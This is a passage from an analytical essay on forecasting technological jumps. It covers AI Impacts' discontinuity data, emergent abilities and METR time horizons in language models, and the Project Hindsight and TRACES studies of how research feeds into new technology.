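| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
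| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

None of the ten events comes from computing, and four concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more, although the image data covered only a couple of years.

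AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) reports an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, which means about a 1% chance of such a jump in a single trend over a decade. The researchers divided the number of these jumps in each trend by the number of years they had studied, then averaged the results across trends.

This way of averaging gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. If one trend had a single jump in 100 years and another had a single jump in 3,900, the average of their rates would be about 0.5% a year, but dividing the two jumps by all 4,000 years would give 0.05%. AI Impacts also pooled the years of all its trends and got a rate of only about 0.02% a year for discontinuities in general, largely because some trends include thousands of years with very little data. The average of the trends' rates is probably the better guide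 to a modern technology, because most of the jumps came after 1800.

Large jumps are rare, but they account for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. A forecaster who ignored them would usually be right but would miss that progress.

### The Great Eastern

When the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for lack of a long record of ships in general. This is a reasonable substitute, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. Between 1637 and 1855 the cargo capacity of these warships grew by about 0.4% a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes more than 400 years. The jump equals 416 years of earlier growth in cargo capacity and 407 years in displacement, the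 ship's weight.

But the warships had not grown at a constant rate. Since 1804 their capacity had increased by about 0.8% a year, and a trend that started then would cut the jump to about 210 years. AI Impacts also tried a curve that keeps accelerating, a hyperbola of the form

capacity = (1/(*c* · year + *d*))^(1/3).

With these constants, the denominator shrinks steadily to zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts an infinitely large ship. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve, depending on the measure of size.

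That is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the curve allows a ship of any size by 1869, no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early, even one a hundred times the size of the *Great Eastern*. The hyperbola also soon failed as a forecast. Someone who trusted it in 1857 would have been less surprised by the *Great Eastern* but badly wrong about the next forty years, since no ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899.

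Sempere uses a different method, counting how long other ships took to catch up, and puts the jump in length at about 40 years. This may be a better sign that a ship was ahead of its time, but nobody can calculate it at launch.

Iron hulls made much larger ships possible, but they do not explain why anyone built one as big as the *Great Eastern*. It never filled its holds and lost money for years before a new owner used it to lay telegraph cable. Ship size was a poor measure of what shipowners wanted, which may be one reason size could jump so far.

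### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable changed this, though it worked for only a few weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily.

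The cable was much faster than a ship for short messages but no faster for long ones. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours, partly because the signals were weak and operators had to repeat them. At that rate, Grace estimates, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. But according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President Buchanan's 149-word reply took only 10 hours. At that speed, a ship would have been faster only for messages longer than about 3,400 words.

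Engineers often rate a communication link by a broader metric, the amount of information it can carry per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both early Atlantic cables. AI Impacts has since found errors in this analysis but expects the conclusion to stand.

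The second cable, in 1866, shows how one jump can affect the measurement of the next. In AI Impacts' data, it carried a short message about 78 times as fast as the first cable, which had been about 32 times as fast as a ship. Yet the second cable counts as the smaller discontinuity, at 1,335 years, because the earlier trend now included the first cable, which made the trend much steeper. The first cable had failed eight years earlier, so anyone sending a message in early 1866 still had to use a ship.

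People can expect even a jump of 2,085 years. Telegraphs already worked on land, and promoters of the transatlantic cable made five attempts to lay it between 1857 and 1866. Someone following those attempts could not have known which would succeed, but would have known roughly what success would mean. The size of the jump shows how badly ship speeds predicted the change, and an engineer who looked at the cables could have predicted it much better.

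### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first known superconductor, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. From then until 1986, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by an average of 0.41 K a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 K, and in 1987 a related one reached 93 K. The second gain, of 58 K, would have taken 141 years at the earlier average rate but took one year, so the discontinuity is 140 years.

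The result here also depends on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. With an exponential from 4.2 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, the jump would equal only about 34 years of progress at the earlier rate, too small for AI Impacts to call it large.

Progress was also faster after the jump. A forecaster who treated the jump as a one-off and went back to adding 0.41 K a year would have expected a record of about 95 K in 1993, but the actual record that year was 133 K. AI Impacts puts the average rise after the jump at 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old rate.

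Grace noticed the same pattern elsewhere. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, forecasters should expect faster progress after a jump.

The new rate may not last. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that the superconductor record at ordinary atmospheric pressure stayed at 133 K from 1993 until 2026, when a team at the University of Houston reached 151 K. That averages about 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before the breakthrough. AI Impacts' average is higher partly because its data run to 2015 and include hydrogen sulphide, which needs enormous pressure to superconduct at its record temperature.

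### Were the cases chosen to jump?

AI Impacts looked for jumps where people had suggested it would find them, so its rates are probably too high for technology in general. For this reason, the researchers describe their results as a loose upper bound.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the problem by starting from 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a "big" discontinuity.

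Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Among the technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, the first one came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 at the earliest, or about 1% a year. Sempere assumed that a third of the twelve big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave four in 50 technologies, or roughly 10%. Multiplying 1% a year by 10% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate.

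The match is partly luck, because the one-third was a guess and Sempere judged the jumps by eye. But the guess has some support. A commenter on the post who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation noted that the project had already studied seven of the fields where Sempere considered a big jump plausible, and had found large, robust jumps in three. The commenter added that a broad field contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in its history does not make a jump likely in any particular trend. The 0.1% is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

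### Choosing the metric

It is always possible to find a jump by inventing a metric that has one. AI Impacts excluded obviously contrived metrics, such as deliveries of sparkling water to one researcher's street, but it still favoured metrics that seemed likely to jump. Grace puts more weight on the number of events than on the number of jumps, since one event can produce jumps in any number of similar trends. Counting events avoids this duplication, but an event needs to stand out on only one metric to be listed, so trying more metrics will still tend to find more events.

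It is more useful to ask which kinds of metric tend to jump. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product that was not its main purpose, such as a ship's size. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three metrics closest to overall value had none, although that is a very small sample and the data were poor. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern because they brought a huge jump in energy per unit of weight but no clear advance in cost.

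The same disagreement comes up in computing. Sempere thought that the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, might have been a big discontinuity. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* replied that computations per dollar had grown at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Someone buying computing power would have noticed no break, so computations per dollar is the right metric for that buyer's forecast.

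### Smooth with hindsight

The opposite complaint is that a determined researcher can always find a metric that did not jump. In a 2021 exchange with fellow AI researcher Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that some step in any development will be "continuous on some level", and that the world can change abruptly anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Once people know what to plot, they can draw a graph with the same rate of growth throughout.

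A commenter on Sempere's post similarly argues that, in the history of technology, a smooth graph drawn later is little help if a few specialists watched the number rise for years without knowing why it would matter. The commenter would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for large groups and their decision-makers.

Sempere replies that the survey did not look for smoothness. For example, radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. If the survey was biased towards smooth metrics, the true number of big jumps would be higher than twelve. This is a good defence of the count, but it does not address the complaint that a smooth curve found afterwards is no use to a forecaster.

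That complaint applies to AI Impacts' hyperbola for ship size, because the researchers fitted it long after they knew how large ships had become. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing the metric and the curve before knowing the outcome. Sevilla and Riedel did so in their forecast for RSA-2048, which they published decades before the date it predicts. They could not have chosen their curves to fit the result, though the curves may still turn out to be wrong.

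## How gradual improvement produces a sudden capability

Several of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection came from technologies that had been improving for years. Steady improvement can produce a jump in at least four ways: an underlying variable may cross a threshold, a task may need many steps that all have to succeed, the last necessary part may become available, or developers may work out of public view. A forecaster has to measure something different in each case.

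### Crossing a threshold

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace attributes the jump to the range of aircraft rather than their speed. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and once they could fly far enough to cross, the record rose by all those gains in speed at once.

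This mechanism works when a new technology must meet a requirement on one quantity (range) before its progress on another (speed) counts, and when it improves faster than the old technology until then. Grace suspects that metrics with such an entry requirement are especially likely to jump. AI Impacts has found at least seven jumps of more than ten years' progress in the speed of passenger crossings, going back to Columbus's second voyage.

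Range does not fully explain the date. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight but suspended it during the First World War, and several teams prepared to fly after the war ended. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber. Aircraft may therefore have had the necessary range somewhat earlier, and a forecaster watching only range might have expected the flight too soon.

Intercontinental missiles offered a better chance of a forecast, because a missile's range depends on its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it must start fast to go far. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance *R* at a ground speed of

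√(*aR*/2),

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 8,000 miles an hour, so no ballistic missile could have crossed the Atlantic slowly. The Soviet Union first tested one of intercontinental range successfully in August 1957. Early missiles of this type flew at about 11,000 miles an hour, which cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

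Grace argues that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted this jump. If rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, there would have been no jump. Grace makes the argument in hindsight, and it supports predicting the jump's size better than its date. But the forecaster would have known the threshold, which was the width of the Atlantic, whereas physicists had to work out the critical mass for a nuclear weapon and the error rate below which quantum error correction works.

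### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

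On a task of 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 0.9 to 0.95 makes success about 200 times as likely, but the chance is still only 0.6%. Someone who ran 50 tests before the improvement and 50 after it would probably see no successes either time. Raising reliability to 0.99 brings the chance of success to 37%, and raising it to 0.999 brings it to 90%, so a task that had seemed impossible becomes routine.

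How sudden the rise in success looks depends on how fast the error rate falls. If it falls by a fixed percentage each year, the chance of success follows a Gompertz curve, one of the S-curves in Sood and colleagues' hindcast. To raise success from 10% to 90%, the error rate must fall about 22-fold, whether the task has a hundred steps or a thousand. The rise starts later for longer tasks but is no steeper. If errors halved every six months, the rise would take a little over two years. At the pace of quantum gates, whose error rate fell a hundredfold in thirty years, it would take about twenty years.

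The formula also assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. If a worker can notice each failed step and retry it once, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.003% to 37%. Learning to check one's work can therefore produce a jump even if the basic skill has not improved.

Data from AI research suggest that the simple formula is too pessimistic about long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, which are autonomous AI programs, complete real research tasks. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If each hour brought the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the agents would have completed only 21% of the longer tasks. In March the rates were 23% and 13%,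 and squaring the first gives 5%. The agents may recover from some of their mistakes. Failures also seem to cluster in certain kinds of work, since success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

### One missing part

A capability that needs several parts, none of which can replace another, appears only when the last part is ready. A project with nine of its ten parts finished may be a month or thirty years from success, so the share of finished parts is a poor guide to when the capability will appear.

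A transatlantic telegraph cable could not carry messages between the two shores until it spanned the whole ocean. Grace reports that a year before the successful cable of 1866, a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when the cable broke and its end sank. That attempt did not improve the record for message speed. After the ship laying the 1866 cable reached port, messages apparently began crossing in less than a day.

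Researchers have found a similar pattern inside language models, AI systems that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when small models learn to continue a repeated sequence. The model does this with attention heads, which are components that select which earlier tokens to use. It needs both heads that select the previous token and heads that find the token to copy.

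The researchers compared versions of a model saved just before and just after it acquired the ability. They put the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model lacked the right attention patterns but was otherwise nearly ready. However, the developers saved the model only once every 1,000 steps for most of its 143,000-step training run, so the comparison does not show how long the other parts had been nearly ready.

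### Development out of public view

A technology can improve for years before it reaches the market. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially. They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, in which engineers created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller.

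Wright's law ties falling costs to growing production, so it gives no reason to expect progress in a technology that is not yet being produced. Records of products on sale, such as the one used in Step And Wait, can also miss a lot of earlier progress. A technology that improves by 30% a year for fifteen years in the laboratory is about 50 times better by the time it first appears in such a record.

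Funk and Magee selected technologies that had improved, so their sample cannot show how often laboratory progress leads to a useful product. But a forecaster can often follow that progress in the technical literature, even if customers never see it.

Secrecy is harder for a forecaster to overcome. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

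The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. With the internal models included, the scores point to a faster rate instead. However, this adds only three models, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

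### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Language models are a good test of these mechanisms because researchers can train many of them, measure them at every stage and examine their internal workings. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Performance typically stays at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

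A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. If an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right half the time, it gives a perfect answer only 3% of the time. At 70% per token the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The model improves gradually, but its exact-match score stays low and then climbs, as it does for any task with many steps.

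A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model whose score rises smoothly with its size, and a test that records only whether the score exceeds a fixed value. The test result jumps when the score crosses that value, even if nothing unusual happened to the model at that point.

The jump is still real for some users. Someone who uses a model to add up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so exact match is the correct metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it rising continuously. For a forecaster this is mostly a question of terminology, because the all-or-nothing score describes the capability and the finer one may help to predict it.

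### Jumps that survive a better metric

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps remained in 8% of the test sets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the choice of metric explains only some cases. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal workings.

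Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained 200 small models of each size, each starting from different random settings, on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As model size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when success became the usual outcome.

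Most studies train only one model of each size, so they will show a sudden jump if one model happens to fail and the next size up happens to succeed, even if the chance of success rose only slightly. The models still fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed, when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error, so exact scoring had not created the split. Models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

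The same researchers then tested a published language model with about half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They reset part of the model to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. Much of what the successful runs learned was how to answer in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence about how jumps occur than about advanced reasoning.

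Baherwani and colleagues found similar randomness within single training runs. They followed models of five sizes, with ten random starts per size. Some of the smallest models never learned the repetition task, while all twenty models of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

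The researchers' experiments on artificial tasks are more convincing than that graph, because a probability that grew by a steady percentage would also look flat and then steep on a linear scale. In the experiments, they tracked the loss, a logarithmic measure of prediction error, and it still had long plateaus followed by sharp drops. When they nudged the model towards the correct attention pattern from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The plateaus therefore came from the difficulty of finding that pattern.

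Du and colleagues found abilities that appear only when a model's loss in its initial training falls below a certain value, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposed definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Loss is an attractive variable to use because it tends to fall predictably as models grow, but this definition identifies the threshold only after some model has crossed it.

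### Time horizons

METR's time horizon combines many pass-or-fail results into a continuous measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed human experts on the tasks and then gave the same tasks to models.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. METR fits a curve to the results that is equivalent to

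*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the model's horizon and β a measure of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

If β is one, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task. After six doublings, when the horizon reaches 64 hours, the chance is 89%. The score on a test of only eight-hour tasks would rise fastest around the third doubling, when the horizon reaches eight hours, and then level off. While success on these tasks was still rare, a forecaster could follow progress on shorter ones.

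The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At about 3.6 months each, the six doublings in the example would take just under two years.

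Horizons can rise smoothly even if models learn individual tasks in sudden steps, because the steps partly average out across a couple of hundred tasks. The estimates for single models are also rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the lower limit to the upper would take more than a year.

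The largest doubt is whether the measure applies to ordinary work. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research is messier than METR's tasks and that forecasts based on the horizon greatly overstate what AI can do. OpenAI's figures support Naam on how capable AI is, since its agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, not 27 hours.

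It is less clear how fast the length of tasks that agents can complete is growing. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam measures the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds much slower growth than the forecasts predicted. Both can be true if the length of tasks that agents sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they complete reliably.

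### Knowing the variable and the threshold in advance

A smooth underlying variable helps forecasters only if they know before the jump which variable to watch and can estimate the threshold. Baherwani and colleagues can explain why a model suddenly learned to repeat a sequence, but the attention patterns changed at about the same time as the ability appeared, so watching them would have given little warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump, which is a stricter requirement than finding one that explains it afterwards.

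An uncertain threshold can still be useful if the variable is moving quickly. If the variable improves at a natural-log rate of *g* a year and the forecaster knows the threshold only to within a factor of *k*, the date is uncertain by

ln(*k*)/*g* years.

With a tenfold uncertainty, a forecast based on the error rate of quantum gates could be off by fifteen years, at the average pace of improvement since 1996. For AI time horizons at the 2026 rate, the same uncertainty amounts to one year. METR's 27-hour time horizon is roughly ten times the two to four hours in OpenAI's own research, so if AI improved at both kinds of task at METR's rate, ordinary research would lag the benchmark by about a year. If Naam is right that reliable performance on real work is improving more slowly, the lag will be longer and will keep growing.

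## Whether preparatory research should count as progress

Forecasters can measure a falling error rate, but much preparatory research has no comparable measure because it consists of a theorem, a new material or a design whose importance is uncertain when it appears. Forecasters have to decide whether such results should change the expected date of a breakthrough.

The argument for counting preparatory results as progress has three premises. Breakthroughs depend on earlier results, specialists can recognise those results when they appear, and each one reduces the remaining work, so the breakthrough becomes more likely or comes sooner. If all three are true, a forecaster who ignores these results is ignoring evidence.

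The premises were true of MD5, where Dobbertin's 1996 collision gave specialists a clear warning. They are harder to defend for most research, which is much further from its eventual use.

### What twenty weapon systems depended on

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. *Project Hindsight* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers traced the origins of the new technology in 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. These included missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a navigation satellite.

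The teams counted research "events", each a new idea together with the work that first examined or tested it. They looked only for what the new system had and its predecessor lacked. If the predecessor had used a cruder form of some technology, they traced that technology back no further than the predecessor's development, generally after 1945. They traced other technology back to about 1945 and accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. They documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

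Of these events, 91% were research in technology and 9% in science. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Basic research directed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach the development of a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

The results strongly support the premise that new capabilities depend on earlier research. Most of the systems drew on roughly 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945, and a single contribution almost never accounted for much of a system's improvement. The project's director expected the first atomic bomb to be an exception, because a few results by a few physicists seemed to account for it.

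But the amount of new research varied widely and was a poor guide to the size of the advance. A lighter howitzer with 40% more range needed only five to seven events, while the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second needed about 50. Polaris A-1, the first of the US Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles, greatly increased the fleet's striking power with surprisingly little new technology, so a forecaster who expected a burst of new research before every large jump would have missed it. Its launch system relied mainly on methods developed for torpedoes before 1945.

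Two teams separately listed events in the development of the same torpedo, and the longer list included about 90% of the events on the shorter one. People looking back at a finished system can therefore largely agree on which research it used.

### Why a second study reached the opposite conclusion

Hindsight's early results alarmed supporters of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds such research, commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). *Where Does Innovation Come From?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) compares the two studies.

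| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment | Five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation |
| What the researchers looked for | Advances over an earlier system | Everything that led to the innovation |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for some science | The 1850s |
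| Last events | During the system's development | The innovation's first appearance |
| Main result | 9% science, 91% technology | About 70% non-mission research |

Non-mission research is work that scientists do for the sake of knowledge, without special regard for its use. In TRACES, it was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight's shorter time window would have excluded much of it.

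The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much the window matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events, which served a specific application. Out of 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, a 20-year window would keep 21 of the non-mission events. It would also keep between 19 and 30 of the other 30, if the final development work among them came at least as late as the mission-oriented research. The non-mission share would then fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is a large drop but would still leave the share far above Hindsight's 9% for all science.

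Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Each TRACES team classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's. A team could have counted the development of a new material as non-mission research, while Hindsight counted it as technology. Hindsight also required an idea and a test of it, which may have excluded science that nobody tried to apply at the time.

The choice of subjects probably mattered as well. When a team compares a missile with an older one, it leaves out everything the two share, including the physics both depend on. TRACES followed new civilian products that had no close predecessor to compare them with. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepts that Hindsight covered too short a period to support any conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

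The magazine article defends the 20-year window on the grounds that there were fewer events towards its start, when there should have been more if the window had cut off a large body of earlier work. This is a reasonable argument, but the decline was partly due to Hindsight's rules, which had the teams stop at the predecessor whenever it had used a cruder version of the technology, and partly to people finding recent work easier to remember.

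Each agency found evidence for the kind of research it funded, but the two results are compatible. Improving an existing machine mostly uses recent, targeted work, while building a new kind of machine also uses older work done for other reasons. A computing capability that nobody has yet achieved is more like a new kind of machine, so a forecaster has to consider research that goes back much further and is less orderly.

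### Recognising useful research in advance

Ferrites are magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory. The TRACES history of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s, when the arrival of computers led to the material's first commercial use. There were no electronic computers in 1895, so the chemistry could be counted as intermediate progress toward computer memory only in retrospect, once engineers had a use for it.

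Preparatory research is easier to recognize as progress when researchers already know what they are trying to build. Hindsight found that 61% of its events were aimed at meeting a specific system's requirements. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. A forecaster could have learned the purpose of such research by asking the people doing it.

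Specialists can still misjudge which approach will work. The Hindsight researchers examined a sample of important scientific contributions by people who were not the recognised experts of the time. They commonly found that the scientists in a field knew about one another's work but disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually succeeded, and that its advocate left the group and found money elsewhere. In at least four cases, the disputed idea later became a dominant technology. A forecaster who had polled the specialists might have underrated the right approach and overrated a rival.

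Dead ends are another problem, since a promising result looks much the same whether or not anything comes of it. The Navaho missile never entered service, so a forecaster who had counted its research as progress towards a working Navaho would have been wrong. Yet the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering calls Navaho a very prolific source of useful technology. More than 80% of the events in Hindsight were used in more than one weapon system. It may therefore be easier to predict that a result will be useful than which breakthrough it will contribute to.

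Forecasters may also lack some of the evidence. AI Impacts notes that people in different parts of the world set the records for buildings, bridges and altitude, and that probably nobody at the time had all the information now available. Secrecy makes this worse. Plausibly, nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and German nuclear programmes.

For this reason, AI Impacts distinguishes between describing past progress and working out what a forecaster could have predicted. It has concentrated on description, partly because the other task requires guessing what a hypothetical forecaster would have known and thought. Its collection of jumps therefore does not show how often preparatory research would have given a useful warning.

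### How much work remains

Even when specialists correctly identify the results a breakthrough needs, they may underestimate what is still missing. In at least three of Hindsight's cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft), development began after officials were assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, but the dates of the events show that it did not. About 41% of Lance's events happened after its development had started, and the figure for the second Minuteman was 60%.

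The report attributes the false assurances to extrapolation. Engineers judge a new system by their experience with older ones, and the more advanced the system, the further they have to extrapolate. These engineers presumably knew far more about their projects than an outside forecaster would, but they still missed much of the remaining work.

Development of the Mark 56 and 57 naval mines went better. The developers built and demonstrated a prototype before production began, and the research events were spread more evenly over time. A prototype tests whether the parts work together, so it gives better evidence of how much work remains than a list of finished parts.

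The order in which researchers solve problems can also mislead a forecaster who counts the solved ones. They often start with the easier problems. Suppose a breakthrough requires ten results, and each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the first nine take 511 months and the last takes 512. A field with nine of its ten results is then only halfway there. (If several groups work on different problems at once, the calculation changes, as the next section explains.)

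A rapid series of results can even come from a line of research that is nearly exhausted. For example, the first result might take a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, with each contributing half as much as the one before. After about two years and three months, the field would have five results and about 97% of everything this line of research will ever contribute. If the breakthrough needs more than twice the contribution of the first result, this approach will never reach it.

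Hindsight gave every event the same weight, which hides such differences. Its report argues that every event a system used was about equally valuable to that system. For example, a transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had still been large, leaky and wax-impregnated. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, attacked the project's methods. According to the article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the most important criticism was that equal weighting understates advances such as the transistor.

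The capacitor argument shows that a system can need a minor part as much as a major one, but not that the two are equally hard to get. A good engineer may be able to supply a missing capacitor within a year, whereas a missing transistor could delay the system by decades.

### Starting from successes

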